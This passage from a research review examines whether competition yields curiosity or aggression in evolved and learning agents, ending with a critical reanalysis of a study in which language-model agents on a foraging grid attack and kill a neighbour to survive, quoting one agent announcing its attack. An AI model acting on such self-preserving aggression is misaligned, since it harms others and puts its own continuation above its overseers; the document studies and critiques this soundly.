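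Baker and colleagues thought hide-and-seek was unlikely to produce more than the six stages they saw, and fewer appeared when they varied the layout less. The game shows the effects rivalry can have without scarcity, such as a shortage of food.

### Long trips inland

The Neural MMO experiments rewarded survival and had at most 128 agents at a time. More recent work has returned to evolution, with far larger populations. In 2025, Bejjani and colleagues used their reward-free world to test whether agents would evolve to make long trips for food.

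In the "Beach" world, agents can get water only from the sea, so an agent that goes inland must return before it runs out of water. In one run where agents had no compass, every agent that started on land had died by step 5,000, while those in the sea multiplied. Some of their descendants wandered ashore, couldn't find the way back, and died there, which moved biomass from the sea to the land. By step 50,000 the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, and the sea could no longer support a large population. The last agent died around step 185,000.

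A population with a compass began the same way. Around step 150,000, some agents started to walk inland, eat, and come back. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps.

This resembles the patch example, except that the agents changed the patches. They depleted the sea, where they lived, and their lost relatives enriched the land. The compass gave them a way back, which foragers in the patch example already have. A forager that tries the unknown patch and cannot return collects only 40 units on average over ten steps, so it should stay on the known patch and collect 50.

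The researchers call these trips mining, and count a run as having mining if uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10% from its peak. The table gives the number of runs, out of four, with mining and with extinction. The last four worlds have different coastlines and measure 512 × 512.

| World | Mining, compass | Extinct, compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
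| Beach, 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beach, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beach, 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beach, 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Beach, 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Island | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Isthmus | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Channel | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Lake | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Some populations mined for a while and then died out, so a run can count in both columns. The compass helped least where agents didn't need it or had no simple way to use it. On the island, a straight line in any direction eventually reaches the sea, and three of the four populations without a compass learned to mine. Around the lake, no single compass direction always leads to water, and only half the populations with a compass learned to mine.

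Bejjani and colleagues ran 192 further simulations in two sizes of Beach world. After adjusting for the compass, they found that mining appeared at about six times the rate in 512 × 512 worlds as in 128 × 128 worlds. The compass raised the rate about 35-fold.

The effect of world size doesn't show that competition was responsible, because larger worlds started with proportionally larger populations. Larger populations also produce more mutations and are less likely to die out before a useful one appears. A 512 × 512 world has the area of sixteen 128 × 128 worlds. If each of those areas had an even chance of producing a successful miner, at least one would do so more than 99.99% of the time, and the miner's descendants could then spread.

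The researchers also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They ran 4 large, 16 medium and 64 small worlds, with the same total area and number of starting agents in each group. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all the large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones. This is evidence against simple averaging, but not against the possibility that one lucky lineage spreads through a large world.

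Scarcity itself does not seem to have encouraged the trips either. Populations in worlds with more starting biomass learned to mine more consistently and were less likely to die out. Bejjani and colleagues think that richer worlds support more agents, and therefore more useful mutations. When the researchers cut mutations to a tenth of their usual size, the populations went extinct. A shortage can make exploring more valuable but leave too few agents alive for the behaviour to evolve.

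No experiment has isolated the effect of competition on exploration. Such an experiment would vary how fast rivals deplete the sea while keeping the number of agents constant, so that the supply of mutations stays the same. The existing runs show that evolution can produce long foraging trips without anyone rewarding them, and that agents need some way to get back.

### Danger, distance and followers

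In the ten-step example, exploring gains 12.5 units, so it is a mistake if the trip uses up more than that. Predators impose a cost of another kind. If a forager that sets out has a probability $d$ of dying before it eats anything, exploring is worthwhile only if

$$62.5(1-d) > 50,$$

which means that $d$ must be below 20%. Once rivals have halved the known patch, staying yields 25 and exploring 51.25, and the forager should accept a risk of up to about 51%. Danger selects against exploration, but less strongly where competition has made home poor.

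The inland trips show the effect of distance. Once miners had cleared the accessible biomass on the island, the trips became harder, more agents died before getting back to the water, and biomass built up on land again until later agents evolved to collect it. The evidence on the effect of danger is less direct. Agents moved more when the researchers weakened attacks, but much else changed too, so safer travel may not have been the cause.

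Agents that move more don't always explore more. In 512 × 512 worlds where agents could attack, blind agents used about 42% of their actions to move and sighted agents about 26%. Yet the blind agents tended to cluster in the corners, while the sighted ones foraged throughout the ocean. An agent that can see food from a distance can find it with less movement.

Rivals can also discourage exploration by following explorers. Suppose a neighbour arrives one step after a forager discovers the 8-unit patch and takes half. The explorer then gets 4 units there, so it does better to return to the old patch for 5. Over ten steps it averages a total of 49 units, slightly less than if it had never left. Laland (2004) describes animals that learn for themselves as producers of information and those that copy them as scroungers. Copying works well while copiers are rare, because most of the animals they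 copy have gathered accurate information themselves. It works less well as copiers become common, until at equilibrium copiers and producers do equally well. A competitive population may therefore evolve a few explorers and many followers.

### Worlds too stable or too erratic to learn from

As noted earlier, information is worth acquiring only if it improves behaviour. Eliassen (2009) applies this point to foraging animals. Whether information improves their behaviour depends on how often their environment changes.

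According to Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), the biologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within each one. The patch example shows why. The table gives the average food collected over ten steps by foragers following each of three inherited rules. The third rule is to try the unknown patch once and then stay wherever the yield was higher.

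| The second patch | Always stay | Always go | Try once, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields 8 in every generation | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Yields 0 in every generation | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Yields 8 or 0, fixed for life but changing between generations | 50 | 40 | 62.5 |
| Yields 8 or 0, changing at random every step | 50 | 40 | 44.5 |

In a stable world, a forager that inherits the right answer does at least as well as one that checks. If each step is independent of the last, a forager can't learn anything about future steps by checking, and it may settle on a patch because of one lucky step. Trying patches and then choosing one beats both fixed rules only in the third row.

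*Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion* uses an evolutionary model of foraging grackles to distinguish two ways an environment can be unpredictable. The best behaviour may change, or it may stay the same but sometimes fail to produce food. In the patch example, suppose that a good patch is empty on a random 20% of steps. Trying once then yields 53.2 units on average, still slightly more than staying. If the patch is empty on 30% of steps, trying once yields 49.7 units, and staying becomes better than exploring. The yield falls partly because the patch provides less food on average and partly because foragers give up on a good patch after one empty step.

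Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the reliability of cues shapes learning. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens bred fruit flies for dozens of generations while pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour. They found that the reliability of these associations over the flies' evolutionary history affected what the flies could learn. This supports the reasoning about exploration only indirectly, because the experiment concerns which cues flies learn from.

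### Dispersal without curiosity

Most of this evidence concerns dispersal, meaning movement away from crowded or exhausted places. A curious forager would keep seeking new places even when its current one was neither crowded nor exhausted.

The agents of Bejjani and colleagues cannot be curious in this sense, because without memory they can't tell a new place from a familiar one. They could evolve an attraction to a sight that happens to be rare, but the attraction would be as strong at the thousandth encounter as at the first. Their trips inland require only a rule such as "go east when carrying plenty of water, go west when running low". If conditions on the beach stay much the same for many generations, selection can build that rule into the weights, and no individual has to discover that there is food inland.

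Leibo and colleagues' clams and the hide-and-seek agents have memory, so they could in principle tell new situations from familiar ones, but their training never required them to prefer the new ones. Leibo and colleagues call their method "exploration by exploitation" because each agent follows the best strategy it has learned so far, and changes in the population keep changing which strategy is best.

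They draw a parallel with the spread of humans out of Africa. They see considerable evidence that climate change and population growth contributed to it, and no evidence that curiosity did. This supports the claim that crowding can drive dispersal on a very large scale, but it is weak evidence that curiosity was absent, since a wish to explore would leave little trace in the archaeological record.

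Competition might still select for curiosity under the conditions Stephens described. If good patches appear in different places in each generation, selection cannot hard-wire a particular route to them. A general preference for unvisited places could then be a simple rule that works well enough, if agents can remember where they have been and searching takes little time or energy.

To test whether such a preference had evolved, an experimenter could let well-fed agents with memory choose repeatedly between a familiar area and a new one. The two areas should look alike, be equally far away and contain no food or rivals. Agents that move only to escape crowds or hunger would have no reason to favour the new area. A preference for it would be evidence of curiosity, especially if the agents came to prefer another new area once the first had become familiar.

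## Does evolution produce inner drives or only useful responses?

Two foragers can attack on the same occasions for different reasons. One attacks whenever it expects to gain more food than the fight will use up. The other weighs food the same way but also values attacking in itself, as much as it values 3 units of food. If a fight uses 5 units and every victim carries 20, both foragers attack everyone they meet, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

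The two foragers behave differently only if a victim carries between 2 and 5 units. The first leaves it alone, while the second attacks at a loss. If the victim carries nothing, neither attacks, because the bonus of 3 is less than the 5 units lost by attacking. An experimenter who removes the payoff, as in the persistence test described earlier, could therefore miss a weak drive. Lowering the payoff gradually would show whether an agent stops attacking at the break-even point or below it.

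Researchers can check for inner drives more directly in learning agents, because they can read the reward function and see what the agents are learning to get more of. If agents inherit their reward functions, the question is whether selection would favour any that also reward something besides food and offspring.

### Searching for the best reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this question into an optimisation problem, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed further. They separate an agent's fitness over its whole life from the reward it learns from while it lives. The best reward function for a given learner is

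$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\{F(h)\}.$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions $r_A$ it could have. $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$. The history $h$ is everything the agent observes and does during a life in $E$ while it learns from $r_A$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. To solve the problem by brute force, a researcher tests the agent with each reward function in many random environments, averages its fitness, and keeps the reward function with the highest average.

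The set $R_A$ always includes a fitness-based reward function, which gives reward only for the events that count towards fitness. The best reward function in the set therefore can't do worse than that one. The experiments tested whether a different one could do better.

In the simplest experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating increases its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, even though thirst doesn't directly affect fitness. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. The best reward function gave agents 0.04 less reward per step when they were hungry and thirsty than when they were only hungry. Some others made agents so keen to avoid thirst that they didn't eat often enough.

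### A reward for opening boxes

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes, which stay in two of the four corners for the agent's lifetime. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens one, it stays half-open for a single step, and the agent has to eat in that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness.

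Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions in two versions of this world. In the first, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the second, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The reward could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location. The table lists the best reward function and the best fitness-based one for each version.

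| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
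| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the best reward function makes a half-open box more rewarding than any other situation in which the agent is hungry. In the second version this reward is still slightly negative, but a learner responds to differences between rewards, and −0.01 is better than −0.05. Agents with this reward function spent the half of their lives without food opening boxes. When food arrived, they already knew the way to both boxes and could start eating at once, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

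The best reward function also gives a higher reward for eating when both boxes are open. This led agents to run back and forth, eating from each box in turn. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter than that, so running gets more food than waiting. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly loitered beside one box. As with thirst, the reward could be too strong. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

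The agents' liking for boxes fits the definition of a drive used here fairly well. They opened boxes for 10,000 steps without finding any food, and in each world they learned whichever route led to the boxes. The reward would still have favoured opening boxes if the food had never arrived. The liking looks less like curiosity, although the earlier paper uses that word, because an agent that has opened the same two boxes hundreds of times can't learn much by opening them again.

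### A reward for variety

A third experiment comes closer to curiosity. The agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent can't see a worm until reaching it.

Singh and colleagues searched over combinations of two rewards, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the agent had not done recently. The best combination was

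$$r = 0.147\,\phi + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after ten steps therefore earns about 0.89, six times the reward for a meal. The next table gives the average number of worms that agents ate in 10,000 steps.

| What the agent found rewarding | Worms eaten |
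|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and variety | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worst because it relied on a faulty model of the world. It built the model from experience, treating its current observations as all the information it needed. After finding a worm in one place, it predicted more there and stopped looking elsewhere. The agent with a reward for variety had the same faulty model but kept moving.

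That agent would probably pass the test proposed earlier, in which a well-fed agent chooses between a familiar area and a new one with no food in either. The second term of its reward doesn't depend on food, so it would keep seeking variety even if all the worms disappeared. But it would also be drawn back to places it already knew perfectly if it hadn't visited them for a while, which is somewhat different from wanting new information.

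The researchers chose the recency term because they expected exploration to help, and the search only set its weight. So the experiment doesn't show that evolution would produce such a term. It also didn't involve an evolving population. The researchers compared reward functions directly, and each agent lived alone.

There is some evidence that a less thorough search can also find useful rewards. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm and found reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. Barto (2010) started from a random reward function and improved it in small steps, which worked in both the box world and the world with food and water. These results make it more plausible that natural selection could find such rewards gradually, though both methods used a measure of success that researchers chose.

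### Why limited learners benefit

In an earlier example, a forager gained 2.1 units of food on average by looking at an unseen patch before choosing where to eat. A forager that can calculate this gain will look whenever looking uses less than 2.1 units. One that plans only a single step ahead will never look, because looking produces no food by itself. If this second forager inherits a reward for looking worth 2.1 units, it will look on the same occasions as the first.

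The two foragers behave differently if unseen patches stop holding more than the known one. The reasoning forager stops looking once it has learned this, while the other keeps looking because it still gets its reward. Giving the reasoning forager the same reward would harm it. With an extra 2.1 units for looking, it would look even when looking used 4 units, and would lose 1.9 units on average.

A learner with enough time and knowledge to find the behaviour that brings the most reward would not need a separate reward for exploring, roughly because a reward based on fitness would lead it to the behaviour with the highest fitness, and no other reward could do better. It would still explore, but only as a means to that reward. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. In their argument, an agent that fully understood the world would do best to care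 only about its number of descendants, but there is evolutionary value in an agent with less understanding also caring about things like food and sex.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how far ahead agents could plan. They used the corridor world again, but let the agents see the worm, which was never more than eight planning steps away. Agents that planned eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward only for eating. Agents that didn't plan acted randomly whatever their reward. For agents in between, adding a reward for variety helped a great deal, and sometimes made up for two or more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues suspect that the benefit disappears for unlimited agents in general, but they showed this only in the corridor world.

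A reward for variety also partly made up for poor memory. When agents couldn't see the worm, one that remembered which corridors it had already checked ate about 0.115 worms per step. An agent without that memory ate 0.075 per step, about 65% as much, when it was rewarded for variety, and almost nothing when it was rewarded only for eating.

Bostrom's argument from usefulness and Ngo's argument from training may therefore apply to different agents. The more an agent can work out for itself, the less it gains from an inherited liking for something that is usually useful. A simple forager can't work out much, so it can gain more from a drive, provided it can learn from rewards.

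An inherited reward also has to last. Machine-learning researchers sometimes add "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end, but the influence of these rewards fades as the agent learns. In the box world with food only in the second half, a temporary reward for opening boxes might have faded before the food arrived. Psychologists think intrinsic rewards, such as the enjoyment of play, last as long as an animal's rewards for food.

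### Inherited standards and hunger signals

The search over reward functions has a precedent in artificial life. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent inherited a neural network meant to supply its goals, and learned by that standard instead of one set by an experimenter. Ackley and Littman put adaptive and non-adaptive agents into an artificial world and compared learning, evolution and the two together. The combination was the most successful at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit to study its long-term stability.

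In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the search sets the primary rewards, which the agent finds good from the start, and the agent learns which situations lead to them. Singh and colleagues point out that Ackley and Littman instead let evolution directly set the value of those situations. Ackley and Littman's result supports the claim that inherited standards can help learners survive. But survival alone doesn't show what the agents had come to value, so the result is not specific evidence for curiosity or aggression.

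The agents of Burtsev and colleagues don't learn during their lives, but they do have internal signals. They live in a row of 900 cells and see only their own cell and the two beside it. Besides the hunger signal described earlier, each agent has a signal for mating,

$$M_R = \min\left\{\frac{R}{R_1},\ 1\right\},$$

where $R$ is its energy and $R_1$ is the level best suited to reproduction. The first agents ate any food they saw, tried to mate with any neighbour, and jumped away if they had neighbours on both sides. The connections from the internal signals to their actions started at zero, so evolution had to find a use for the signals. The researchers compared these populations with others in which they had suppressed the signals.

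| Chance per step of food appearing in a cell | With internal signals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, with the larger population | Survived |

The signals may have helped because trying to mate uses a lot of energy. A portion of food provides enough energy for 200 steps of rest. Each attempt to mate uses as much as 20 steps of rest, whether or not a child is born, so ten failed attempts use up a whole portion. An agent that tries to mate with every neighbour, however hungry it is, can easily starve. Agents with internal signals avoided this by not mating when hungry.

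Evolution did less here than in Ackley and Littman's simulation, because the programmers defined what each signal measured and evolution determined only how agents responded to it. The published population curves are examples, with no count of how many runs ended the same way. Still, the comparison shows that an agent can benefit from consulting its own needs, especially when food is scarce enough to make mistakes harmful but not so scarce that all the agents die. It provides little evidence about aggression because the agents had no way to attack.

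### Agents that choose their own goals

All these agents have fixed standards for life, but people often adopt new goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way for artificial agents to do so. The agent picks a goal, which earns it a reward of 1 when it gets there, and a higher-order function determines which goal is worth picking. He suggests using the total surprise the agent can expect on the way. The surprise at step $t$ is

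$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $\hat V(s)$ is the agent's own estimate of the future reward from state $s$. As long as the estimates stay fixed, adding up the discounted surprises makes all of them cancel except the first, which leaves

$$U = V(s_0) - \hat V(s_0).$$

The agent therefore prefers goals that it will achieve more reliably than it expects. Without discounting, if it would reach a distant patch on 80% of attempts but expects to succeed on 30%, $U$ is 0.5. Once it has learned the true rate, $U$ is zero and it chooses something else. If it had been too optimistic, $U$ would be negative and it would avoid the attempt.

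Some findings about people fit this idea. In one experiment that Gershman describes, researchers asked young children to fetch a pencil, and most took one within easy reach. Children whom the researchers invited to play instead tended to choose pencils they had to jump to reach.

An agent like this might take up fighting because it was learning to fight well, then lose interest once it could predict the result. Researchers who measured only fighting would find no lasting drive, and would miss the agent's lasting preference for activities it could get better at.

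Gershman says that his proposal is not yet a fully developed practical algorithm, and he doesn't simulate its evolution. He does suggest a role for selection. An agent free to choose its own rewards could decide to find everything wonderful, but one that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. Selection could remove the worst ways of choosing goals without fixing the goals themselves.

### Curiosity has the stronger case

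The evidence that evolution can produce a drive to explore comes from animals as well as simulations. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. A learned association between exploring and food does not easily explain this behavior, because a reward learned this way normally loses its appeal unless food keeps following it, and the appeal of exploring lasted. Exploration therefore passes a check close to the persistence test. Children also begin to explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association.

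The simulations add a reason why selection would favour such a drive, which is that it should help agents adapt to a wide range of problems. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014), a survey of how agents choose what to learn, gives the same reason for building curiosity into machines. The main gap is that the agents with rewards for boxes and variety had no rivals, so the experiments don't show whether a drive to explore would survive among neighbours who follow explorers and eat what they find.

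The evidence on aggression is mostly about behaviour. Turchin and Burtsev's agents evolved to attack from a starting population that did not, and those of Bejjani and colleagues attacked less when attacks did less damage. But both groups' agents inherit rules for acting and have no reward function that could evolve to favour attacking. The drop in attacks also took place over generations, not within any agent's lifetime. The experiments with inherited rewards can't show whether a drive to attack evolves, because their agents live alone and have nobody to attack. At present, there is better evidence for curiosity as an evolved drive than for aggression, although this is partly because researchers have tested for such a drive only in the case of curiosity.

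Nothing obvious prevents selection from favouring a reward for aggression. In the world with food and water, disliking thirst was useful because thirst interfered with eating in every environment. If rivals always interfered with eating, a reward for driving them off might be just as useful to a short-sighted learner. Evolution can also shape social rewards. In the predator-prey simulation discussed earlier, some prey evolved to find each other's company unrewarding.

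A reward for attacking may be harder to maintain, though. An inherited reward works well when the same behavior stays useful across generations. Opening a box is useful however many other agents do it, but in the hawk-dove game the value of fighting falls as more of the population fights. A strong taste for fighting would therefore become less useful as it spread. This might matter less for predation like that in Bejjani and colleagues' world, where a victim's body always contains food and sighted populations attacked at similar rates in different runs.

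An experiment could settle much of this by giving evolving learners a heritable reward function with separate weights for eating, visiting unfamiliar places and harming another agent. All but the weight for eating would start at zero. If the weight for harm rose over the generations, the researcher could test agents individually, outside the population, gradually reducing the food that victims carry and giving each agent time to learn of the change. The amount of food at which an agent stopped attacking would measure the strength of its drive.

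## Aggression in agents that learn without evolving

Zador and LeCun expect machines that never evolved to lack animals' drives for dominance and survival. Reinforcement learners offer a test of this because they did not evolve. If such a learner comes to attack rivals when it is rewarded only for food, then aggressive behaviour doesn't require a history of selection, although an aggressive drive might.

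### Two players and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of learners on a game called Gathering. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks up, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Players can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Removing a rival brings neither player a reward or penalty, so the beam is useful only for getting more apples.

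The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training. When the firing rate changed with later learning, it nearly always rose.

To see why scarcity matters here, suppose a player can pick at most 1 apple per step. It spends 5 steps aiming, without picking any apples, and then removes its rival for 25 steps.

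| Apples growing per step | Each player's share | Apples lost while aiming | Extra apples while the rival is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Firing stops being worthwhile once there are nearly enough apples for both players. Leibo and colleagues also found that even patient learners stayed peaceful where apples grew back faster than one player could pick them. But below 1 apple per step, further scarcity doesn't change whether firing is worthwhile, because the gain is always five times the loss. This result depends on the game's rules, under which fighting uses no energy and nobody starves, unlike in the earlier example of foragers guarding a patch.

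Removing a rival for longer encourages firing because it leaves more apples for the attacker. The attacker therefore gains from the harm itself, as in Bejjani and colleagues' world.

Patient learners fired more than impatient ones, probably because the benefit of firing comes later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away counts for 78% of an apple now, and with a factor of 0.9 it counts for only 7%. Learners with larger neural networks also fired more, but they cooperated more in Wolfpack, a second game in the same paper, where two wolves get a larger reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. This is a reason not to conclude that more capable agents are generally more aggressive. In both games, larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder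 to learn than hunting alone.

These players became aggressive without evolving and without being rewarded for aggression, but this doesn't show that they acquired a drive. Many researchers consider their class of learning algorithm the leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, so a trained player might well keep firing for a time after it stopped gaining anything by it. The experiments didn't test this, and if it happened, habit would be a more likely explanation than a drive.

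### From a shared orchard to private territory

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts a larger group of learners in an orchard that they can destroy. At each step, a missing apple has a 10% chance of growing back if five or more apples remain within two cells of it, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and zero if none remain. A patch that the learners pick bare therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The beam in this game removes any learner it hits for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty.

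For roughly the first 900 games, apples were plentiful, and the learners had no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it. But they were getting better at picking, and soon no apples were left halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about game 1,500, they learned to fire the beam where apples were very scarce, because removing a rival left more for themselves. They then began to fire where apples were less scarce, and later where apples were fairly plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because some pickers were always out of the game and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learners often ran out of apples before the end.

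The spread of firing from scarcity to plenty looks rather like Ngo's account of how a useful means becomes a lasting motive, but it can't reveal a drive, because firing never stopped being useful. In a comparison of policies from late in training, a learner that fired did better than one that didn't, however many of the others fired. The group as a whole would have done best if seven of its members had not fired, so this was an ordinary social dilemma.

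In another version, only one of the twelve learners could use the beam. That learner took over a small part of the map, kept the others out, and picked slowly enough for its apples to grow back. It collected more apples than any of its rivals, which stripped the rest of the orchard. Perolat and colleagues then gave every learner the beam and divided the map with walls. Where each region had a single entrance, the first learner to work out how to guard one took most of the apples for a long time. With more entrances, or no walls, being first brought no such advantage. The learners had arrived by trial and error at something like Brown's rule about defence.

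### Language models on a grid

The learners in both games practised for millions of steps in the world where researchers then observed them, but agents run by large language models need no such practice. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. When the model runs an agent, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words and the model replies with an action. The model's weights stay fixed, so the simulation neither trains nor selects it.

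*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models on a 30 × 30 grid based on Sugarscape, a foraging simulation from the 1990s. Resting uses 1 unit of energy per step, moving uses 2, and reproducing uses 150. A food source provides 50 units and then disappears. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. They can keep notes from the last three steps. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal, not even survival.

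The models were competent foragers. They also travelled further before turning than a random walker would, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign of goal-directed exploration. But a random walker keeps doubling back, so any agent that walks straight to food it can see would produce the same result.

In longer runs with two rich patches of food and a limit of 60 agents, agents run by GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. Agents run by GPT-4o kept moving around the map. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that these agents have a drive to explore that doesn't depend on immediate need. Moving uses twice as much energy as resting, so the behaviour needs explaining, but curiosity is only one possible explanation. The published maps show where agents spent their time, not whether they preferred places they hadn't visited. An agent with three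 steps of notes might not recognise a place it left ten steps ago, unless it kept copying the information forward. A model that has to name an action at every step may also simply tend to name a move.

### Two agents and nothing to eat

The best-known result comes from a much smaller experiment. Two agents run by the same model start next to each other in a world with no food. Each has 20 units of energy, enough for about 20 steps of rest or 10 moves. Killing the other agent would roughly double that, but it could only postpone death. The agents can't see far enough to know this.

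Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with the usual prompt and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added. The table shows the attack and sharing rates under the usual prompt, and the attack rate with the added sentence. The last column comes from a separate task in which an agent had to cross poison to reach treasure.

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for the treasure despite poison |
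|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Some agents announced their attacks in advance. One wrote to its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

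The evidence is much weaker than Masumori and Ikegami claim in calling this the first empirical demonstration of genuine survival instincts in language-model agents. They cite the effect of the added sentence as support, arguing that if GPT-4o had been playing a game all along, telling it so would not have changed how often it attacked.

### What six trials can show

The paper doesn't state how many trials each rate is based on, but six is very likely, because every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth. The reported spread in how often agents shared also suggests six. If one trial out of $n$ contains $x$ acts of sharing and the others contain none, the mean is $x/n$ and the standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{n}$. With the added sentence, GPT-4.1-mini has a mean of 2.83 and a standard deviation of 6.94, which matches one trial with 17 acts of sharing and five with none. Two other entries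 fit the same pattern.

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the usual prompt and in one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The effect may well be real, but six trials per prompt are too few to establish it. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in 30% of trials in the long run would still have about a 12% chance of no attacks in six.

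Two statements in the paper don't match its own results. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and under the usual prompt the smaller Gemini model attacked as often as the larger one. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit the claim. They also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking only under the usual prompt, but according to the table, it attacked under that prompt and stopped when the prompt mentioned a game.

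One of the quoted agents also gives its neighbour's earlier attack on it as a reason for attacking. This is puzzling because attacks kill in this world, and it leaves unclear how many of the attacks were retaliation.

The prompt matters more than any of this. It sets no survival goal, but it states that running out of energy means death and that the agent can "attack and kill" others to get their energy. It also gives the agent's age in steps survived and lists who has attacked it, and the agent must report its thoughts and feelings at every step. A model given no goal has to infer one, and staying alive is the obvious inference. Masumori and Ikegami tried softer wordings, such as "attack" without "kill", and found similar behaviour in preliminary runs, so the particular verb probably doesn't matter much. They don't report a version that omitted the fact that attacking yields energy.

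GPT-4o's attacks are still interesting because no one told it to attack, and most of the other models had the same information and didn't. But the description of its situation included a need that an attack could meet, a means of attacking and a victim.

### Poison and treasure

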